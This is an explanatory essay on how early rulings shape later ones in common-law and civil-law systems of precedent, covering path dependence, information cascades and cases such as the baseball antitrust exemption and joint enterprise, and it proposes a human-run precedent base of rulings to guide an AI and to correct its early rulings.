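# How early rulings shape later ones in systems of precedent, and how an AI's early rulings could be corrected

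## What is a system of precedent, and what would one be for an AI?

A precedent is a past ruling that later decision-makers must follow or take into account. The use of precedent is most developed in the common law, the legal tradition that began in England and spread to the United States and much of the Commonwealth. Judges built large parts of the common law, including contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), case by case and without a founding statute. The doctrine that courts should stand by earlier rulings, including ones they would not make today, is called stare decisis.

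The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts individuals, who treat their past decisions as shortcuts and reopen them when in doubt, with institutions, which often treat past decisions as constraints whether or not they still think them correct. Someone who regrets last year's choice of builder, for example, can hire a different one this year without having to explain why. The common law goes further than most institutions, since a court without the power to overrule a ruling has to apply it even when convinced that it is a mistake. The first court's decision on a problem therefore matters a great deal, even though that court has less experience of the problem than any later one.

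### One dispute and three later cases

An invented dispute shows how precedent works. In 1930 a woman orders a clock by post. The carrier finds nobody at home and leaves the parcel on her doorstep, where a thief takes it. She sues the carrier for the price, and the case reaches the country's highest court. Both sides agree about what happened but disagree about who, by law, bears the loss when a carrier leaves goods at the right address and someone steals them. The judges reason that doorstep theft is rare and a second trip is expensive. They rule that the buyer bears the loss, so the woman loses her case.

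Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the parties dispute only the facts. This one creates precedent because the court had to settle a question of law. A common-law judgment typically contains the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the answer, and the result for the parties. The answer is the holding, or ratio decidendi, and it is the part that binds later cases. Suppose the judges also remarked that a carrier who dropped a parcel in the road would have to pay. That remark would be obiter dictum, something said by the way, and later courts may disregard it.

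The holding can be hard to identify because judges seldom label it, and even when they do, their exact words do not bind later courts. The 1930 holding, for example, could be about clocks, parcels, or anything a carrier brings to a house. The Encyclopedia gives a real case in which a manufacturer had to compensate a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ginger beer was a beverage, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Each description gives a wider holding than the one before. The court's reasoning usually indicates which one to use, but sometimes it leaves the matter unclear.

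In 1938 a thief takes a box of shoes from a doorstep in another town. The trial judge thinks the 1930 ruling is unfair, but shoes do not differ from clocks in any way that matters, so he follows it and the carrier wins.

In 1955 a buyer writes on the order form that nobody is to leave the parcel unattended, and the carrier leaves it anyway. All the factors in the 1930 holding are present, but an appeal court, junior to the court that made that holding, decides for the buyer on the ground that a buyer who has forbidden doorstep delivery does not bear the loss. The appeal court has distinguished the precedent, which means that it declines to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The precedent stays in force. The Encyclopedia gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new holding must keep all the factors in the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the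 old result on the old facts. The 1955 holding meets both limits, because the woman with the clock gave no such instruction and would still lose. The court may not rely on a fact that was already present in 1930. If the first doorstep faced a busy street, the 1955 court cannot distinguish its case on the ground that the doorstep faced a busy street, because that would imply that the first court decided its own case wrongly.

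By 1990 theft from doorsteps is common, and carriers can hold parcels at a depot at almost no cost. The highest court hears another buyer's case and overrules the 1930 ruling, declaring that it is no longer law and that a carrier who leaves goods unattended bears the loss. The buyer wins even though the carrier acted while the old rule stood, because common-law courts normally apply an overruling to past events as well as future ones.

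The appeal court could narrow a holding that it had no power to overrule. One theory explains this by treating a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons. On this view, the 1930 court decided that, given everything before it, the reasons favoured the carrier. Later courts must accept that decision as correct, but they may ask whether a new fact tips the balance. This theory fits the practice better than treating a holding as a rule, like a clause in a statute. If it were such a rule, a junior court that narrowed it would in effect be amending a senior court's legislation.

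One objection is that a judge who thinks the balance never favoured the carrier could limit the precedent to cases about clocks and doorsteps in 1930. The reply is that the new fact must itself supply a better reason for the opposite result, and the difference between shoes and clocks supplies none. This assumes that judges can compare reasons across cases this finely, which some theorists deny they generally can.

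### Which rulings bind which courts

When the trial judge followed the highest court in 1938, he was obeying vertical stare decisis, a court's duty to follow the courts above it. When the highest court hesitated in 1990 over its own old ruling, it was dealing with horizontal stare decisis, a court's duty to follow its own past decisions. Barrett (2013), in *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement*, written when she was a law professor and not yet on the US Supreme Court, describes the vertical duty as having no exceptions and the horizontal one as "shape-shifting". Federal trial judges in the United States hardly observe the horizontal duty at all. It is close to absolute in the federal appeal courts, where the judges hearing a case cannot overrule the court's earlier decisions. Only a larger group of the court's judges, which rarely sits, can do that. In the Supreme Court, the horizontal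 duty is a soft rule of policy.

In the UK Supreme Court case *Willers v Joyce*, Neuberger (2016) explained that the English Court of Appeal must follow its own decisions with few exceptions, while High Court judges should generally follow one another's decisions but are not bound to. The House of Lords, the Supreme Court's predecessor, treated its own past rulings as strictly binding until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them where that appeared right.

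A court must follow or distinguish a binding authority. A persuasive authority gives it a reason to think an answer is correct, but the court may still reject that answer. *Willers v Joyce* concerned this difference. The Privy Council in London hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories, and most of its judges also sit in the UK Supreme Court. English judges give its rulings great weight, but it is not a UK court and its rulings do not ordinarily bind them. Neuberger held that a trial judge must follow an older English ruling that binds her, even if a Privy Council ruling contradicts it and she feels sure that the Supreme Court will side with the Privy Council. The only exception is when the Privy Council has expressly directed English courts to do otherwise. He reasoned that the doctrine should be simple to apply, and that lawyers can argue endlessly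 over whether a change in the law is a foregone conclusion.

The Encyclopedia finds that predictability justifies repeating an apparent mistake better than equal treatment or people's expectations do. If the carrier in the clock case won when it should have lost, it was lucky, and fairness does not require giving the next carrier the same luck. People are entitled to expect courts to follow past rulings only if courts have some independent reason to do so. Predictability matters because judges err and disagree, and if they mostly follow past rulings, people can forecast what a court will do and plan around it. That benefit has to be weighed against the harm a bad rule does, so on the Encyclopedia's account it would justify a milder doctrine than the one many common-law countries have.

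### Weight from a series: jurisprudence constante

Civil-law systems, which rest on legislated codes and include those of France and most of continental Europe, have a weaker doctrine of precedent. The official French view is that courts apply law and do not make it. For a long time, French law on civil wrongs rested on five short articles of the Civil Code, and a judgment that cited none of them was defective. Lawyers still argued from a vast body of decided cases, but the judgments did not mention those cases.

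The weight that such cases acquire is called jurisprudence constante, roughly "settled case law". Fon and Parisi explain in *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems* that no single decision binds a court and a divided line of decisions carries no weight, but once the decisions become uniform, courts treat them as a source of "soft" law and take them into account. The practice also exists in the United States, in Louisiana, which has a civil code. Dennis (1999), a federal appeals judge deciding a product-liability suit under Louisiana law, started from the principle that the state's courts interpret and apply law and do not make it.

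Under jurisprudence constante, the clock ruling of 1930 would not have bound later judges. The judge in the shoe case, who thought that ruling unfair, could have decided for the buyer, and the question would have stayed open until courts converged on an answer. This protects later litigants from one court's early error, but carriers and buyers might wait years to learn who bears the loss. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025), which compares the work of judges with the effort to make AI systems act on human values, cites a 1929 essay by Robert Henry, who thought the civil-law practice might be the simpler, more certain and more adaptable of the two. A series of ten consistent rulings is better evidence than a single ruling if ten judges thought the question through, but hardly better if nine of them copied the first.

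### Lasting, wrong and entrenched

An old ruling can be lasting, wrong or entrenched, and these three properties are easily confused. A ruling is lasting if it stays in force for a long time. It is wrong if the reasons the law allowed the court to consider did not, on balance, support it. It is entrenched if it has become hard to change, whether or not it is right. Age is easy to observe, but it is poor evidence that a ruling is wrong or entrenched, since a ruling may have stood for a century because it was sound and nobody saw a reason to challenge it.

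The US Supreme Court's decision about a Spider-Man toy shows the difference between the three. In 1964, in a case about hop-picking machines, the Court had held that a patent holder cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. Stephen Kimble later sold Marvel his patent on a glove that shoots foam string, in return for a lump sum and 3% of future sales with no end date. When Marvel discovered the 1964 ruling, it asked the courts to confirm that it could stop paying, and Kimble asked the Supreme Court to overrule the earlier decision. Writing for the majority in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC*, Kagan (2015) accepted the broad scholarly view that such royalties often help competition, but kept the rule. It had governed licences for half a century, and businesses might have arranged contracts around it. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent statutes without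 changing it. It also belonged to a "whole web of precedents", so overruling it could threaten others. These reasons concern how disruptive a change would be, and they would have applied equally to a good rule. Kagan did not accept that the economists had shown the ruling to be wrong in law, because she doubted that the 1964 Court had based it on economics.

Her opinion also blurs the distinction by saying that stare decisis matters only so far as it sustains incorrect decisions, since "correct judgments have no need for that principle to prop them up." As the Encyclopedia's entry shows, precedent also matters when a legal question has more than one acceptable answer. When an innocent person buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the original owner, and arguably neither is mistaken. Once a court has chosen, precedent holds later courts to that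 choice even though it was not an error. Such a ruling may be both old and disruptive to change without being a bad one.

A ruling can also go bad with age. The judges of 1930 may have been right about doorsteps as doorsteps then were.

### Precedent for an AI

An AI precedent base is a collection of human rulings on particular cases, used to guide an AI in new ones. The people who make and revise the rulings are its panel. The argument for having one starts from the limits of written rules. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a town that forbids vehicles in its park. The rule clearly bans cars, but its wording does not settle whether it bans a bicycle, a pushchair or an ambulance on its way to a heart-attack victim, and adding definitions creates more borderline cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a paper applying Hart to AI, argues that the problem is far worse for the abstract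 words developers use to instruct their systems, such as "helpful" or "fair". A model given only the word will interpret it in its own way, which may not be what the developers meant. In Hart's account, courts decide the doubtful cases one at a time, each with reference to earlier ones, until the decisions establish what the rule means.

A panel could do the same for an AI. Suppose a company tells its AI assistant to respect people's privacy, and a man asks it to open his elderly mother's messages because she has stopped answering the phone and he fears she has fallen. The instruction does not settle whether the assistant should open them. The panel rules that the assistant may tell him when she last used her phone but not show him what she wrote, and it stores the facts, the answer and its reasons. When an employer later asks about an employee who has not come in to work, the assistant can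 compare the two requests and follow the first ruling or distinguish it. Researchers have proposed similar systems. The 2024 paper leaves open which decisions would become precedent and how much each would weigh against the others. The choice between stare decisis and jurisprudence constante is one form of that question.

A panel's ignorance is greatest at the start, when nobody has yet seen how the system behaves or what people will ask of it. Hart, in a passage that Caputo quotes, named "our relative ignorance of fact" as the first handicap of anyone who tries to regulate the future. In its first month, the panel cannot know how many worried sons are in fact estranged husbands looking for someone who has left them, so it rules on the story as told. It then reasons from its ruling about the mother's phone when it rules on carers, landlords and former partners. These later rulings are dependent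 rulings, meaning that their results rest on an earlier one. Where the whole body of rulings ends up therefore depends partly on where it began, which economists call path dependence. If the panel learns after two years that a large share of such stories are false, it can withdraw the first ruling quickly, but it must then either review every ruling that rests on it or leave those rulings in place for a reason it no longer accepts.

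## How does an early ruling shape the rulings that follow?

Stare decisis obliges later courts to build on earlier rulings, so the common law is path-dependent by design. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that this dependence takes three forms, which she calls increasing returns, evolutionary path dependence and sequencing path dependence. She draws on economics, biology and rational choice theory to describe them.

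### Increasing returns, evolution and sequence

Under increasing returns, each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely. In the Spider-Man case, for example, each licence, later case and amendment that took the 1964 patent ruling as given added to the Supreme Court's reasons for keeping it in 2015.

The way judges reason can have a similar effect. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) holds that respecting a precedent means treating it as decisive evidence and adjusting one's other beliefs to fit it. A judge who treats the clock ruling this way may come to believe things that the 1930 court never decided, such as that carriers owe little care to customers who aren't home, and then apply that belief to a parcel left in the rain.

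In evolutionary path dependence, long quiet periods separate changes in the law, and each change starts from the doctrine that already exists. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, describe the biological idea behind this: natural selection keeps the fittest of the available forms, which need not be the fittest possible. American courts once held that a person injured by a carelessly made product could generally sue the manufacturer only if the two had a contract, with an exception for products that were dangerous by nature, such as poisons. In 1916 New York's highest court widened the exception to let the owner of a car with a defective wheel sue its manufacturer without a contract, reasoning that a car is also dangerous if its maker is careless. A legislature starting afresh might have made manufacturers pay whether or not they had been careless, but the court was working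 from negligence law and the existing exception, and it made them liable only for carelessness.

Sequencing path dependence arises when a court faces several alternatives and considers them a few at a time. Suppose nobody has settled whether the buyer, the carrier or the seller bears the loss when a thief takes a parcel from a doorstep. A lawsuit is usually between only two of them. The highest court has three judges, who disagree about who should pay.

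| Judge | Should bear the loss | Next best | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Buyer | Carrier | Seller |
| Brook | Carrier | Seller | Buyer |
| Cole | Seller | Buyer | Carrier |

If a buyer sues a carrier first, Adams and Cole outvote Brook, and the buyer bears the loss. Another buyer then sues a seller, and Brook and Cole put the loss on the seller. The seller tries to recover the money from the carrier. Adams and Brook would rather make the carrier pay, but the court has already held that carriers do not bear this loss, so the seller bears it.

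Now suppose that the first case is between a seller who has refunded a customer and the carrier. Adams and Brook make the carrier pay. When a buyer later sues a carrier, Adams and Cole put the loss on the buyer, and the ruling that spared sellers stops the buyer from passing it on to the seller. If the first case is between a buyer and a seller, the same voting leaves the carrier with the loss. The judges never change their minds, yet the loss always falls on whoever was absent from the first case. This is a version of the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the outcome depends on which case sets the first precedent.

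An outcome can depend on its history without being a bad one. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt the popular claim that markets get stuck with inferior products, which is usually illustrated with the standard typewriter keyboard. They distinguish three kinds of persistence. Some is harmless because the original choice was as good as any other. Some is regrettable because a choice that was sensible given what people knew turned out badly and is now costly to change. Some is remediable because a feasible and worthwhile correction exists, or once existed, and nobody made it. They count only remediable persistence as a failure.

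The clock ruling would have been regrettable while doorstep theft was growing but depots were still expensive. It would have become remediable once carriers could store parcels at almost no cost and the highest court had a case in which to change the rule. Liebowitz and Margolis found no empirical support for remediable lock-in in private markets, where someone can profit by offering a better product, but noted that less is known about other settings. Economists disagree about whether litigants put similar pressure on courts. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

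### Embeddedness and unnoticed change

A ruling is much harder to change when a lot of other law rests on it. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls this embeddedness and measures it by how many parts of the law depend on a particular approach. Suppose that courts have used the clock ruling to decide when a buyer's insurance begins, whether a seller owes a refund and when payment is due. A court that overrules it in 1990 has to work out what happens to each of those rules. If no other rules depended on the ruling, the court could drop it easily, however old it was. The number of rulings that depend on it is therefore a better guide to how entrenched it is than its age.

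Bell adds that a rule is most deeply embedded when the structure or organisation of the legal system supports it. The rules that keep second-hand testimony from juries are arguably an example. They are tied to the use of lay jurors, so a court cannot easily rethink them in isolation. He also observes that path dependence affects whether the law deals with a problem at all. After 1930, buyers who knew they would lose might turn to insurers instead of suing, and the courts would then have few occasions to reconsider. On Bell's account, each society finds its own balance between law and other institutions, so one country might leave stolen parcels to insurers and another to judges. He does not assume that history has led either away from an ideal rule.

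Precedent may also prevent judges from noticing that conditions have changed. *The Path Dependence of the Law* (Gillette, 2000) points out that a judge who has a precedent to follow has less need to justify her decision, as long as she sees nothing new in the case. She only has to ask whether the case resembles the old one, whereas without a precedent she would have to ask how often thieves take parcels and what it costs a carrier to prevent it. By 1970 the carrier's lawyer would cite the clock ruling, and neither side would have much reason to bring evidence about theft. Distinguishing does not help much here, because it depends on some feature that sets one case apart, and a gradual rise in theft affects every case alike.

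Gillette's claim about detection is tentative, and he weighs it against the benefits of precedent, which restrains judges with unusual preferences and lets people predict what the law will require. In his account, whether courts rely too much on precedent depends on how easily judges can tell bad precedents from good ones. If he is right about detection, telling them apart will be hardest where a long run of routine decisions has left no record of changed conditions.

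### The facts of the first case

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge and legal theorist, thought it a merit of the common law that courts decide the case first and settle the principle afterwards. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, disagrees. A court that makes a rule is deciding how future disputes of the same kind should be resolved, so it needs an idea of what those disputes will be like. Schauer argues that judges will tend to treat the one dispute before them as typical.

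Schauer relies on three findings from psychology. The first is availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. The second is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first value or example they meet, even when experimenters tell them to ignore it. The third is issue framing, in which a description that emphasises some considerations leads people to neglect the rest. Schauer expects the first case to frame later ones in this way, so that a judge who tries to imagine future disputes will mostly imagine ones that share its striking features. The duty to decide adds to the problem, because a judge concentrates on reaching the right result between the two parties in front of her. People concentrating on one task miss things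 in plain view, as when pilots busy with the controls fail to see another aircraft.

The judges of 1930 heard about a clock, a rare theft and an expensive second trip. If the first parcel had contained medicine and the doorstep had been the shared entrance to a block of flats, they might have imagined different future cases and made a different rule.

Schauer's main example from real law is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, decided in 1964. An Alabama official had won libel damages over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, and the US Supreme Court had almost no experience of libel when it heard the case. The Court held that a public official cannot win a libel suit without proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer reports that no other country adopted this rule in the following forty years. He argues that the same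 judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had been asked to write a general law of libel, though he does not claim that the rule is a bad one.

In another of his cases, from 1999, the Court had to decide how judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert in that case blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a tyre that its owner had driven until it was bald and repaired badly several times. The Court made a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how common they are.

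These examples cannot show what the Court would have done with different facts, and Schauer acknowledges that they may be unrepresentative. He still thinks they support the view that the distortion is frequent, and he suspects that it is pervasive, but a few chosen cases are weak evidence of frequency.

Defenders of case-by-case lawmaking answer that judges also learn from a real dispute. The Supreme Court has justified its refusal to rule on abstract questions partly by saying that concrete facts bring "a realistic appreciation of the consequences of judicial action". A judge who has heard from the woman with the stolen clock knows what the loss meant to her, which someone drafting a general code might not think to ask. Schauer accepts that judges learn from cases, but he replies that people also learn something real about hurricanes from last week's hurricane and still overreact to it,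 so the experiments already measure the net effect of the information and the overreaction. His reply depends on how closely the experiments resemble a court. Some of the anchoring studies he cites did test judges, but an appeal court also has written arguments, several members and time to think. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds his account of the risks very persuasive but suggests that his verdict on the common law may be too harsh.

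The objection that cases give courts information is stronger for later courts than for the first. A court with twenty decided cases can compare them and see which features vary. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models judges who have to learn the facts of a dispute, find the doctrine that resolves it and express that doctrine through a single case from which later courts must reason. The first court does this with no earlier cases to compare, and later courts inherit a rule tied to the facts that produced it.

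Schauer also does not think that courts reliably correct such rules afterwards. Courts see mostly the cases in which a rule works badly, so they may tinker with a rule that is right 99% of the time. But precedent protects rules that really are mistaken, and their influence can spread into other doctrines. Schauer concludes that some of the harm may remain even if courts are free to overrule the original decision. Psychology alone cannot settle whether the tendency to tinker with good rules or the tendency to preserve mistaken ones is stronger.

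### How a cascade starts

Judges may treat early rulings as evidence and follow them even when they have no duty to. Economists call the result an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each person rationally follows earlier ones and so adds no new evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of work on the subject, and its basic model can be applied to courts.

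Suppose several courts of equal rank face the doorstep question one after another. Either the carrier or the buyer ought to win in law, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone studies the question. Each judge studies it and forms a private view that is correct with probability *p*, where *p* is greater than one half. The judges' errors are independent. Each judge can see the earlier rulings but not the private views behind them. She gives the ruling that is more likely to be correct, and if the evidence balances exactly she follows her own view.

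Judge Reid rules first, with only his own view to rely on. He thinks the carrier ought to win and rules that way, so everyone can infer his view. Judge Shaw is next. If he agrees with Reid, he rules for the carrier. If he disagrees, the two views cancel out and he follows his own, ruling for the buyer. His ruling therefore also reveals his view. Suppose he rules for the carrier.

Judge Tate then concludes that the buyer should win. She knows of two views for the carrier and one, her own, for the buyer. Her view cancels one of the other two, which leaves one for the carrier, so the carrier's case is correct with probability *p*. She therefore rules for the carrier despite her own view. She would have done so whichever side she favored, so later judges can't infer her view from her ruling. Judge Usher, who comes next, knows the same two earlier views that Tate knew, plus her own. She rules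 for the carrier too, and so does every judge after her, in a cascade that began because the carrier led by two views.

If Reid and Shaw had disagreed, their rulings would have cancelled and Tate would have been in Reid's position. The judges can therefore be taken in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability *p*², both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and otherwise the process starts again with the same odds. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

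(1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| Accuracy of each judge (*p*) | Chance that a judge deciding alone is wrong | Chance that the cascade is wrong | Accuracy a later judge needs to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 31% | above 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | above 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% | above 0.99 |

With *p* at 0.6, a cascade starts after just under four rulings on average, and there is a 97% chance that one has begun after ten. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that a judge whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Shaw's ruling is then a less reliable sign of what he thought, and the chance of a wrong cascade at 0.6 rises to 37%.

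Suppose that a hundred courts in a row have ruled for the carrier, with *p* at 0.6. Only the rulings of Reid and Shaw carried any information, so the odds that the carrier ought to win are the same as they were after two rulings: (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 69%. If a hundred judges had each reached that conclusion independently, the odds would be (0.6/0.4)¹⁰⁰ to 1, a number with eighteen digits. The two lines of cases would look the same to a lawyer counting results. A settled line in a civil-law system is weak evidence for the same reason when most of the judges copied the first few.

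Following the others still makes sense for each judge, because Tate errs 31% of the time in a cascade and would err 40% of the time on her own. Later courts are worse off because they never learn what she thought. If 101 judges each ruled on their own view, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

The order in which judges rule matters as well as their views. If the first two of four judges privately favour the carrier and the last two favour the buyer, all four will rule for the carrier. In the reverse order, all four will rule for the buyer.

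A slightly better first judge can make the outcome worse. Suppose Reid is right 61% of the time, everyone else is right 60% of the time, and they all know this. Shaw will now defer to Reid even when he disagrees, so the whole line follows Reid and is wrong 39% of the time instead of 31%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most eminent from swaying the rest.

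### Breaking a cascade, and the duty to follow

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a better-informed judge can break it. Suppose that Judge Vane comes after the hundred rulings and has an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps because she has handled many carriage disputes. If she concludes that the buyer ought to win, her view favours the buyer by 4 to 1, while the cascade favours the carrier by 2.25 to 1. Together they give the buyer a 64% chance of being right, so she should rule for the buyer. At accuracy *q*, her view outweighs the cascade if *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than 2.25, which means *q* must be above about 0.69, the probability that the cascade is right. If the courts know how accurate Vane is, the next judge with an accuracy of 0.6 will rule for the buyer even if his own view favours the carrier, so her single ruling will have reversed the direction of the cascade.

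If the earlier rulings bind Vane, she has to rule for the carrier, and the best evidence any court has had on the question has no effect. Her ruling becomes the hundred and first for the carrier.

A strict duty to follow precedent can also do harm earlier. If Reid's ruling binds every later court from the start, Shaw's view never counts, and the whole line of rulings is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 31% if judges were free to differ. But a judge who knows that his ruling will bind others may study the question harder. Reid would have to raise his accuracy from 60% to about 69% to match the result the free judges reach together.

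Bikhchandani and colleagues report that if the correct answer can change over time, the evidence behind a cascade becomes outdated, and eventually someone goes back to relying on her own view. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and each year there is a 2% chance that events reopen the question and make both answers equally likely again. A judge who was free to differ would go back to relying on her own view after 33 years, but a judge bound by the precedent would have to keep following it, however much had changed.

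### Do courts behave like this?

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies the idea to the US federal appeal courts. These courts are divided into regional circuits, and a ruling in one circuit may persuade the others but does not bind them. In the model, each court has some private information about how the Supreme Court would read the law and also sees how other appeal courts have ruled. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on the earlier ones and less on their own information.

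Daughety and Reinganum illustrate this with a federal law whose basic provision six circuits held constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down. If six courts ruled independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, all six would be wrong about 0.4% of the time. In the cascade model, all six would be wrong 16% of the time, because only the first two need to be wrong. This makes the herding explanation plausible, but they chose the case to illustrate their model, and one example cannot test it. The six courts could also have made the same mistake separately by reading the same earlier Supreme Court decisions in the same way.

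Their more worrying point is that agreement reached by copying makes review less likely, and so makes mistakes harder to correct. In the basic model, a little new evidence is enough to break a cascade. In the American system, that evidence would often have to come from the Supreme Court, which rarely reviews a question on which the appeal courts agree.

*The Path of Law* (Taboni, 2025) collected more than 1,300 decisions in which a circuit faced a legal question for the first time, on issues active between 1993 and 2021. The circuits split on 35% of the issues. This does not refute the cascade model, which predicts that the first two courts will disagree 48% of the time if each has an accuracy of 0.6. Courts breaking away after two or more others have agreed would be evidence against the model.

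In Taboni's model, courts differ in ideology as well as in what they know. A court learns most from another that shares its outlook, but a ruling against the earlier court's leaning can also be informative. If a conservative court rules for the liberal side, a more liberal court can infer that it too would have preferred that result. In the data, greater ideological distance between two courts made a split more likely when the earlier court had ruled in line with its relative leaning, and less likely when it had ruled against it. Taboni also found patterns in the order of decisions that would be hard to explain if courts ignored one another. Former law clerks told him that their judges treated other circuits' rulings as guideposts and did not always follow them. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that courts learn from earlier rulings, rather than a cascade, in which judges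 set their own views aside entirely.

The main doubt about applying the model to courts is that judges explain their rulings. The law professor Eric Talley argued in 1999 that cascades of precedent arise only under restrictive conditions, partly because a written opinion can convey much more than the result. If every judge set out her evidence and how strongly it supported each side, later judges could combine it, which in the model eventually leads them to the right answer. Taboni replies that judges write the opinion after choosing the outcome and have to support that outcome, so the opinion may not fully describe what they knew. What a judge writes when she follows a ruling she doubts is therefore important. The trial judge in the 1938 shoe case thought the clock ruling unfair and applied it anyway. If he says so in his opinion and gives his reasons, a later court can count his view against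 the ruling. If he only cites the precedent, he will appear to have agreed with it.

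## Have poor early rulings lasted in practice?

Courts have kept some early rulings for decades after judges began to doubt them, and have dropped others within about three years. Three that lasted concern baseball, murder and the law that American federal courts apply. In each case, later judges learned things the first court did not know, and the reasons they gave for keeping the ruling often had little to do with whether it was right.

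### Baseball and the antitrust laws

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade between the states. From 1887 professional baseball clubs ran a reserve system, which tied a player for his whole career to the club that first signed him. The club could trade his contract without asking him, and other clubs agreed not to approach him. A Baltimore club from a rival league sued the two established leagues, and the US Supreme Court decided the case in 1922 as *Federal Baseball Club v. National League*. Oliver Wendell Holmes, by then a justice, wrote for a unanimous Court that baseball games were local exhibitions. Teams crossed state lines to play, but he thought the travel incidental, as when a law firm sends a lawyer to argue a case in another state. On that view the business was not interstate commerce, so the antitrust laws did not apply.

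The Court knew that baseball was a large business. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), which retells the history, records that the Baltimore club's lawyers described a colossal investment and clubs in different states that shared gate receipts. But the earlier justices could not have known that radio and television would soon earn the clubs large interstate revenues, or that the Court would later take a much broader view of commerce. They also had little evidence of how the reserve system worked. Justice Douglas remarked in 1972 that the Court was seeing a full record of the system in operation for the first time.

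In 1953 the Court kept the exemption in *Toolson v. New York Yankees*, in a single paragraph and "without re-examination of the underlying issues". It gave four reasons: Congress had known of the ruling for thirty years and left it alone, the clubs had built their business on it, overruling it would apply to past conduct, and any change ought to come from legislation. None of these bears on whether Holmes was right about commerce. The Court also reinterpreted the old ruling. Holmes had decided that baseball games were not interstate commerce, but the *Toolson* Court treated him as having decided that Congress never meant to cover baseball. This allowed the Court to count Congress's silence as agreement.

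The Court then refused to extend the exemption to theatres and boxing in 1955 and to football in 1957. In the football case it admitted that if it were considering baseball for the first time, it would have no doubts about applying the law.

In 1969, the St. Louis outfielder Curt Flood was traded to Philadelphia. He refused to go, sat out a season and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against him, five to three. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion conceded that baseball was a business engaged in interstate commerce and called its antitrust exemption an "aberration", but one that had stood for half a century. Members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on the subject since 1953, and the few that passed one house would have extended the exemption to other sports.

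Douglas, who had joined the *Toolson* opinion, wrote that he had "lived to regret it". He pointed out that Congress had also declined to pass bills exempting professional sport in general, so its inaction proved nothing either way. Justice Marshall thought the Court had weakened the players politically. The major leagues had only about 600 players, and treating baseball differently from every other sport had cut them off from other athletes who might have lobbied with them. Distinguishing a bad ruling normally limits the damage it does, but if Marshall was right, it also removed much of the pressure to overturn this one.

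The reserve system ended without action by the Court. In 1975 a labour arbitrator ruled that two pitchers who had played a year without signing new contracts were free to join other clubs, and the players' union then bargained for a system of free agency. In 1998 Congress passed the Curt Flood Act, which applied the antitrust laws to the employment of major-league players but left the rest of the exemption in place, including for the minor leagues and the location of clubs. The Act changed little for major-league players, who had already had free agency for two decades. On one reading, it strengthened the rest of the exemption by leaving it unchanged.

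The ruling may have done less harm than its poor reasoning suggests. The trial judge in Flood's case found that even Flood's witnesses accepted the need for some kind of reserve system, though they wanted a looser one. But the exemption did stop courts from examining whether the clubs had gone too far.

### Joint enterprise in English law

Under English law, a person who helps or encourages a crime is guilty of the same crime as the person who commits it. This rule is harder to apply when one partner goes further than planned. In 1831 two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them beat the landowner's watchman with a bludgeon. The judge ruled that the other thief was guilty of the attack only if the pair had also meant to resist capture with extreme violence. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court found that the courts had kept to this approach, in substance, until 1984.

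In that year the Privy Council decided *Chan Wing-Siu*, an appeal from Hong Kong by men who had taken knives to rob a flat, where an occupant died in the robbery. It held that if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them commits a second, the other is also guilty of the second if he foresaw that it might happen and carried on, even if he did not intend it. In a murder case this meant, strangely, that the man with the knife was a murderer only if he meant to kill or seriously injure, while his companion could be a murderer merely for having foreseen that the other man might do so.

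The Privy Council's judgment referred to only two English cases, and neither supported the new rule. The apple case and a number of later ones pointed the other way, but nobody had cited them. The judgment dealt with public policy in two sentences, which implied that without the new rule the companion would go unpunished. In fact he would still have been guilty of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

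English courts could follow the ruling but were not bound by it, and the Court of Appeal at first read it more mildly, as requiring some understanding between the partners that violence would be used if necessary. John Smith, a law professor, pointed out that the Privy Council had not required this. The Court of Appeal accepted his criticism and adopted the harsher rule, and the Privy Council then quoted the Court of Appeal with approval. Each court could now cite the other, although neither had gone back to the older cases.

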